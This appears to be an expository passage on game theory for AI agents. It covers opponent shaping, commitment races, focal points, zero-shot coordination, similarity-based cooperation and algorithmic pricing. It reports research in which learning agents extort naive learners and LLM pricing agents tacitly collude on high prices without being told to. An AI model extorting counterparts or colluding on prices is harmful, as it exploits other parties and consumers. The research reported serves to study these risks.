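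Mutual steering can also lead to cooperation. If Ana and Ben both use the extortion rule above, they soon defect permanently and earn 1 each. Either would then earn 1.8 by always cooperating with the other, so each has a reason to become more generous. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar process in neural networks that could adapt to an opponent during a game.

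In one experiment, a network trained against many fixed strategies learned to work out its opponent's strategy and find a best response. A second network, trained against the first, learned to extort it. When two networks that had learned extortion trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

In the main experiment by Weis and colleagues, agents played half their games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, without knowing which they were facing, and learned to cooperate. When the researchers told the agents who they were facing, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents learned to defect. Better information about the opponent led to a worse result because agents that had it did not need to learn to adapt during a game, and adapting was what let others steer them. These experiments used small networks and only the prisoner's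 dilemma.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a learning rule that exploits naive learners but cooperates with copies of itself. It uses only its own payoffs and the moves it has seen. In the prisoner's dilemma, it averaged 3.96 points per round against a naive learner, which averaged 0.90. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds and the new rule in only 16%. When the researchers kept the rule's policy fixed after the first match, the naive learner cooperated in just 14% of rounds, so the exploitation depended on the policy changing over time.

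Copies of the rule averaged 2.93 points each with one another. During training, Lee and colleagues scored each copy on the average payoff of both, so their cooperation did not arise purely from self-interest.

### Chicken against a player who gives way

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. The first number in each cell is Ana's payoff.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
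|---|---|---|
| **Ana swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ana goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Ana can predict Ben perfectly and always chooses her best response. If she predicts that he will swerve, she goes straight. If she predicts that he will go straight, she swerves, because 1 is better than 0. Ben knows this, so he commits to going straight. He gets 4 and she gets 1.

If neither could predict the other, they could each go straight half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium with an average payoff of 2. Ana's perfect prediction therefore halves her payoff. Ben needs only a very simple model of her, in which she sees what he is going to do and gives way. He doesn't have to be certain that she will. If both would otherwise swerve and get 3, committing to go straight raises his average payoff as long as Ana gives way more than 75% of the time, since 4 × 0.75 = 3.

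The plan fails if both players go straight. Lee and colleagues ran a Chicken tournament with these payoffs. It included M-FOS and SHAPER, two earlier shaping methods trained against naive learners.

| Player | Against the naive learner | Against the other shaper | Average over all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 3.91 | 0.06 | 1.34 |
| SHAPER | 3.92 | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| Naive learner | – | – | 1.53 |

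Each shaper took almost everything from the naive learner, leaving it with 0.98, but the two shapers crashed into each other in nearly every round. Although the naive learner lost to both, it had a higher average than either. Lee and colleagues' own rule also crashed against the two shapers most of the time, but averaged 2.92 against copies of itself. These rankings depend on who takes part, and the shapers would probably have done better with more naive learners to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, where a failed attempt to exploit lowers the score less, both shapers finished well above the naive learner.

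### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could face this problem on a large scale. Agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences give in to credible threats when resisting would be worse, and make threats when they expect the other side to give in. So each wants to commit before the other does.

One agent commits "before" another if it decides without considering the other's decision, while the other predicts its commitment and adapts to it. Ben can therefore be first even if he commits a year after Ana makes her decision. An agent that keeps thinking may learn that its opponent has already committed, and its best response is then to give way. This creates pressure to commit early, when an agent knows least about the situation and is most likely to choose badly. Two agents that commit without knowing about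 each other may make a crash unavoidable.

Commitments can lead to conflict even when they aren't aggressive. Two AI systems might each resolve to punish anyone who makes unfair demands, but have slightly different ideas of what is fair. When they meet, each regards the other's reasonable demand as an attack. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing them.

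Critics reply that a sensible agent would not reliably give way. If Ben commits to going straight, Ana can swerve with probability 0.7 and otherwise let the cars crash. Ben then expects 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, less than the 3 he would get if both swerved. If he knows her policy in advance, he has no reason to commit. If he commits anyway, she expects 0.7 instead of the 1 she would get by always swerving, and they crash 30% of the time.

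This works only if Ben takes her policy into account before he commits. Suppose he has to choose one policy for many opponents. A fraction *f* of them always give way to a committed driver, the rest do so with probability 0.7, and all of them swerve if he does. Committing earns him

4 × (*f* + 0.7 × (1 − *f*)) = 2.8 + 1.2*f*

on average. This is more than 3 whenever *f* is above one sixth, so a fairly small number of pushovers is enough to make commitment pay, even though it leads to crashes with everyone else.

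Agents can also sincerely disagree about what is fair. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 10 points, and Ana thinks 5 each is fair. To keep Ben from gaining by demanding 6, she has to accept that demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. If Ben sincerely believes he deserves 6 and demands it, they lose all 10 points more than a sixth of the time, even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

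Another objection is that people seldom ruin each other over threats, partly because they care about their reputations. Kokotajlo answers that software could bind itself much more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code, and that reputation may matter less between very powerful agents. One proposed remedy is a mandatory delay before any commitment takes effect, during which agents can withdraw it in response to what others have done. This could start a new race over who withdraws last, and agents that cannot talk to each other would need the procedure built in.

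An agent could also settle on a bargaining policy before predicting what particular opponents have committed to. If Ana did this, she would not give way merely because she foresaw Ben's commitment. She would be choosing to know less about him for a while, even if she had the memory and processing power to model him. If Ben did the same and they settled on incompatible policies, they could still crash.

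## How do agents coordinate without communicating?

Agents that cannot exchange messages can still coordinate without detailed models of one another. They may find the same option obvious, follow the same convention, know that they are alike, or meet often enough for each to learn which behaviour works. All of these can take less computation during play than reasoning about nested beliefs, but they fail in different situations.

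### What makes an option stand out?

Agents can coordinate without communicating by picking a focal point, an option that each expects to stand out to the others. The economist Thomas Schelling made focal points famous in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked a group of students when and where they would meet in New York if they could not arrange it beforehand. Their most common answer, according to *Schelling Coordination via Agentic Loops*, was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal.

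Deeper reasoning alone cannot tell agents which option to coordinate on. Suppose Ana and Ben win a prize if they name the same city. Each should name the city they expect the other to name, and adding another layer of "she thinks that I think" doesn't identify that city. In level-*k* terms, if level-0 players choose every city equally often, no higher level has a reason to prefer one. If level-0 players slightly favour Paris, a level-1 player picks Paris and so does every level above it, so reasoning past level 1 adds computation without changing the choice.

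The city has to come from something the payoffs leave out, such as its name or its fame. Players who ignored these would have to choose at random, and would match once in 26 tries if the task were to name a letter. Otherwise, the chance of a match is

P(match) = Σ *p*(*x*) × *q*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities that Ana and Ben pick option *x*. If both pick Paris with probability 0.8 and London with probability 0.2, they match 68% of the time. If Ben's preferences are the other way round, they match 32% of the time.

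In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with 16 language models and 301 people. They set 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some had to match a partner's answer, and some had to give a different one. The table shows how often two people, or two independent copies of a model, gave the same answer.

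| Task | Two people | Two copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

Most of the models' success at matching required no thought about the partner, since copies of the same model already agreed 58% of the time when they had no reason to. Some answers do suggest strategic reasoning, as the share of answers naming the number 1 rose from 5.8% when the models could name any number to 78.8% when they had to match. However, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with its copies less often when it was trying to match (79%) than when it wasn't (89%).

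Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies of the same model. When they could give any answer, they agreed 36% of the time, still far more often than people did. They were also better than people at giving the same answer when asked to match and worse at giving different answers when asked to differ, though by smaller margins than copies were.

Similarity helps copies of a model give matching answers but makes it hard for them to give different ones. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time even when the task was to differ. The models did better when they first wrote a long list of answers and then picked one at random. More random sampling also helped them differ, but made them worse at matching. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports the same contrast in other games. It adds that two copies that need different roles can do worse when they know they are identical,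 because this knowledge gives them no way to decide who takes which role.

The obvious choice may also differ between models and people. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one, participants had to pick the same prize as a partner from champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy and nothing. Most people chose money, and two people picked at random would have matched about 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and would have matched about 54% of the time. In another question, many models picked 1979 from a list of years that included 2000, because 1979 was the only prime number.

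Longer reasoning did not help. When GPT-oss-120B reasoned more, it often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order. A hint about the partner was more useful. When models had to choose from five times of the week and were told to answer as someone from Nottingham would, they picked Saturday night nearly every time, as most people had. The hint did not help with every question, but it gave the models a common starting point, which extra layers of reasoning cannot provide.

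Focal points can also settle a mild conflict of interest. Aharon and colleagues used a game in which two players separately assign discs on a board to one player or the other. A disc's owner scores its value if both players agree on the owner, and both lose 20% of its value if they disagree. Pairs of people scored 51 points between them. When a GPT-oss model replaced one of them, the total rose to about 61. A fixed rule that gives each disc to the nearer player, without modelling the other player, scored 66 or 76 depending on which side used it.

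### Conventions that strangers do not share

Agents that can watch one another may also create an obvious choice where none existed. In an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues (2026), language-model agents saw which option the others currently favoured and could change their own. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* reports that groups using Llama 3 70B reached consensus up to a size of about 30, and those using GPT-4o up to about 80. Groups using Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached consensus even with 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

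A convention formed in one group may mean nothing to an outsider. The card game Hanabi is a standard test of this. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and work together to play them in order for a maximum of 25 points. They have a limited supply of hints, which point out the colour or number of someone's cards. Experienced players give hints extra meaning, such as "play this card now", but nobody may explain that meaning during the game.

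Programs often learn such games through self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. The copies can settle on any code that works among themselves, and training does not favor codes that other agents could interpret. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working well with an independently developed partner from the first game.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hengyuan Hu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players score only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play each settle on one of the nine, so two agents trained separately match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. During training, Other-Play randomly relabels the partner's interchangeable levers, so choosing a 1-point lever again averages 0.11 points. The agent learns to pull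 the 0.9 lever instead, as do other agents trained the same way. However, the programmer has to know in advance which parts of the game are interchangeable.

Off-belief learning, which the same group introduced in 2021, instead changes how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. The agent assumes that its partner chose them by some fixed reference policy, such as acting at random, and works out its own best play on that assumption. The game Cat & Dog shows the effect. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal too, or end the game and gain 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and gain 0.5.

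If Bob assumes that Alice switches the light at random, he learns nothing about the animal from the light. Guessing would earn 0 points on average, so he declines. Alice then does best by removing the wall, which earns 5 points for certain. Programmers can repeat the procedure, using each result as the next reference policy, so that agents learn more elaborate signals in the same order. Each repetition requires more training.

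The free light earns 10 points if both players read it the same way and loses 10 if they don't. If *s* is the probability that they read it the same way, signalling earns 10*s* − 10(1 − *s*) points on average, which is more than 5 only when *s* is above 75%. For two strangers who each pick a code at random, *s* is 50%.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gave language models this game, and they often signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro treated a lit bulb as the natural signal for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for a dog. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time at first, but only about 5% after the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information even for a copy. The much smaller Qwen3 14B usually took the safe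 option.

Newer models did not consistently do better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had. Giving both players a short text of general coordination principles worked, and the models then consistently chose the safe 5 points. The players shared an approach to such games, although they had not agreed on a code for this one.

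Later in 2026, the strongest models did much better when they could write and test a program before playing. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to two hours to write a program that would play a game with programs the model had not seen. Each model tested its program against copies of itself, and Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners for its tests. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, where partners have to form a convention during play, agents trained by self-play scored 145 with their own copies and −81 with agents from other training runs. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with their own copies and 172 with others.

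GPT-6 Astra's programs worked better with strangers' programs than any earlier method did. The models might have remembered published solutions, although GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens. Programs by different models also worked together in two newly designed kitchens, though weaker models did worse at this.

In Hanabi, the researchers also tested programs with two kinds of outside partner. The first kind was bots from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which learned from over 100,000 games played by people. The second was the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows written conventions popular with human players. The table shows average scores out of 25.

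| Player | Own copy | Separate run of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, after reading the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

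Off-belief learning almost solves the problem of coordinating agents from separate training runs, but its agents fail with the Will-Hanabi bot because they don't know its conventions. Reading those conventions brought the score of Fable's program with the bot close to 21.1, which is what the bot scores with a copy of itself. It also lowered the program's score with the other bots by about a point, which suggests that the people those bots learned from used somewhat different conventions.

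The finished programs choose their moves without consulting the language model, so nearly all the computation happens before the game. Chirra and colleagues suspect that the programs fall short of 24 points because it is hard to write code that updates beliefs over a long history of hints. For the last row, they combined the two approaches by training a neural network through self-play and penalizing it for departing from the program's choices, so that it could learn to track long histories while keeping conventions that others would understand. They tested all of this with bots, not people.

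### Cooperating with someone similar

When two agents' interests conflict, they may be able to cooperate just by knowing how similar they are. In the extreme case, the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agents are exact copies. Programs that read each other's code can check for this. It is harder for neural networks, because at least one of the two would have to take in a network no smaller than itself, and most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) instead gives the agents a single number that measures how different their policies are.

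In the main example, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each player's designer chooses a threshold, and the player cooperates if the difference it observes is at most that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. Suppose Ana's designer lowers hers to 1 − *x*, for some *x* up to one half, so that she defects more often. The gap is now *x*, so Ben sees a larger difference and cooperates with probability 1 − *x*. Ana cooperates with probability 1 − 2*x*. Each time Ben cooperates she gains 3 points, and each time she defects she gains 1, so her average payoff is

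3(1 − *x*) + 2*x* = 3 − *x*

She loses by being less cooperative, and raising her threshold also lowers her payoff because it too widens the gap. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, though with this noise only if its payoff is at least twice that of mutual defection. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

When Ana's designer changes her threshold, the change causes Ben to see a different number, so ordinary causal reasoning supports cooperation. This avoids the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. The number has to be credible, though, because Ben's response would no longer protect him if Ana could submit one policy for measurement and then use another.

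Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn this in a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating means approximating a complicated function. The payoff was −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. When networks only took turns learning a best response to each other, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the networks first practised with exact copies and with random opponents, which taught them to cooperate only with the copies. When they later trained against each other, 26 of these runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the practice stage, but less after training against each other.

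Language models can use a similarity score without any such training. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached a threshold between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and never above that.

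The score in this experiment was fixed before the models chose, so defecting could not lower it. Cooperation therefore had to come from treating one's own choice as evidence about the other player's. Suppose Ana thinks there is a probability *b* that Ben would switch if she did. Under the payoffs used earlier, abandoning mutual cooperation would earn her *b* + 5(1 − *b*) = 5 − 4*b* on average, which is less than the 3 she gets from mutual cooperation when *b* is above one half. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and seldom about the total for both players, which suggests that they were not cooperating out of loyalty to their own kind.

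The source of the score had little effect on the models' choices. Several cooperated even when the researchers told them that it compared random coin tosses or die rolls. When the models judged their similarity to one another from written answers and explanations, they gave high scores throughout, even to models that behaved very differently. A single score takes little processing to use, but an agent still has to determine whether it measures similarity in the decision at hand. For example, an agent will get nothing if it cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini because their answers to a moral questionnaire agree.

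### What if an agent cannot count to the last round?

Repeated play can support cooperation between agents that are nothing alike, because each can punish the other for defecting. But this threat fails if Ana and Ben both know that their prisoner's dilemma will last exactly 100 rounds. Neither can punish a defection in round 100, so both defect then. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

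Limited memory can block the argument at its first step. Suppose each player uses a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states, each with an action and a rule for which state comes next. An automaton needs only two states to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever, but it needs 100 to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last. Ben's automaton takes the same action in each of the first 99 rounds, so Ana's can keep track of the round only through its own state. If Ana's returned to an earlier state, it would repeat its earlier actions and never reach the defection.

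The latest an automaton with 99 states can first defect is round 99. If Ana defects then, the payoffs used earlier give her 5 points followed by 1, the same total as cooperating in both rounds. Defecting any earlier loses her points. Mutual cooperation in all 100 rounds is therefore a Nash equilibrium if each player's limit is between 2 and 99 states.

Abraham Neyman proved results of this kind in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985). He also showed that near-cooperation can survive with more states than rounds. For any whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and both players' limits lie between *T*^(1/*k*) and *Tᵏ* states, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/*k* of the payoff from full cooperation. The players choose their automata at random in that equilibrium. In constructions of this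 type, the players open with long random sequences that each must remember, which uses up states they would otherwise need to count rounds. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994) showed that cooperation disappears if both players' limits grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

The theorem limits only the automaton that plays, not the reasoning of whoever chooses it. The limit is also very tight by the standards of real software, since a program can count to 100 with seven bits of memory. Inability to count rounds will therefore rarely be why today's AI agents cooperate. A more likely reason is that they do not know which round will be the last.

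A preference for using less memory can undermine cooperation, even though a fixed limit on memory can support it. Ariel Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) studied a game without a last round, in which each player wants the highest average payoff and, among the automata that achieve it, prefers the one with the fewest states. If both players always cooperate, neither ever uses the state that would punish a defection, so each does better to delete it. The other can then defect without being punished. Rubinstein concluded that cooperation cannot be a solution if each player's automaton has to remain the best choice at every stage of the game. An agent that deletes whatever it hasn't used recently may lose the threat that kept its partner cooperating.

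### Do pricing algorithms model their rivals?

Sellers face a similar repeated game. Each could win customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if they keep prices high. Keeping prices high without an agreement is called tacit collusion. The idea that independent algorithms might learn to collude in this way dates to around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). The best-known experiment is by Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*.

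Their sellers used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. In the main version, two sellers repeatedly chose one of 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous round. That gave each seller 225 possible situations and a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 numbers, each an estimate of the long-run profit from charging a certain price in a certain situation. After each round, the seller updated one entry:

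new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the seller learns and δ how much it values future profit.

After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the two sellers earned on average about 85% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought them over ordinary competition. With three sellers the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%. When one of the two sellers was forced to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price, so undercutting was unprofitable.

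The table records that low prices now tend to lead to low profits later, partly because the rival retaliates. It doesn't represent the rival's goals or beliefs, or even predict its next price. The sellers are what Mu and colleagues call zero-order agents, which treat each other as part of the environment, but they can still sustain a system of threats.

Researchers disagree about whether the sellers learn threats at all. Abada and Lambin (2023) argued in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* that high prices may come mainly from poor exploration, because sellers settle on them before discovering that undercutting would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues observed retaliation, which counts against this explanation in their main example, but a high price alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the result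 also depends on when prices change and what the sellers can observe.

Language models can reach high prices with far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (first circulated in 2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and profits and could write down plans and insights for its later rounds. The instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion, yet prices rose well above the competitive level. They rose less when the instructions pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually brings more sales. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues claim to be the first to test experimentally whether language-model agents collude on their own.

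The GPT-4 agents' plans often mentioned the risk of a price war, and the researchers identified this concern as one cause of the high prices. The concern involves at least a simple conjecture about the rival, that it will cut its price if the agent does. It does not show that the agents represented what the rival believed. "Avoid price wars" is common business advice, and two copies of a model that both follow it will keep prices high even if neither considers the other in particular.

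*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies used identical or nearly identical sellers, and argues that differences in patience make collusion harder to sustain, so the laboratory result may not extend to markets where sellers differ in this way. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier show why patience matters. Let δ again be the value of next round's profit relative to this round's. Keeping the price high forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), while undercutting once and then competing forever is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The high price is better only if δ is above one half. If Ana's δ is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.4, Ben does better by undercutting her, however patient she is.

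Understanding the other player better can also end cooperation. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* includes a 30-round prisoner's dilemma between a language model and an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers read the model's beliefs and intentions from its activations after each sentence of its reasoning trace. In one example, from round 14, the model first became confident that its opponent would cooperate whatever happened, and its probability of defecting then rose sharply. Similarly, a seller that recognised that a rival would always cooperate could undercut it without fear of retaliation.

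### When does a partner's behaviour have to be predicted?

In the milk problem, two agents can coordinate with almost no model of each other. Ana and Ben need exactly one carton every day and still cannot phone. Each tosses a coin to decide whether to buy. If they bring home exactly one carton, each makes the same choice the next day. Otherwise, both toss again. Each day of tossing has a one-half probability of success, so they need two days on average to settle into different roles. Each has to remember only their own last choice and whether it worked.

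Ana's rule also succeeds if Ben buys milk every day. The first day she happens not to buy any, they end up with one carton, so she keeps not buying. The rule fails if Ben alternates, because he has switched each time she repeats a choice that worked. Over time, they bring home exactly one carton on only a third of days. If she remembered what he did yesterday and expected the opposite today, she would succeed every day. She would still only be predicting his behaviour, without modelling his beliefs or goals.

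Modelling other agents poorly therefore does little harm when both agents adapt, or when a common origin or a shared rule already makes their choices fit together. It does the most harm when the partner follows its own pattern and won't adjust, as with the Will-Hanabi bot. Better modelling does not solve every failure either. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) lists wrong assumptions about other agents and shared weaknesses among similar agents as separate risks. For example, two copies of an agent heading for the same narrow door may predict each other perfectly and still need a coin toss or a rule to decide who goes first.
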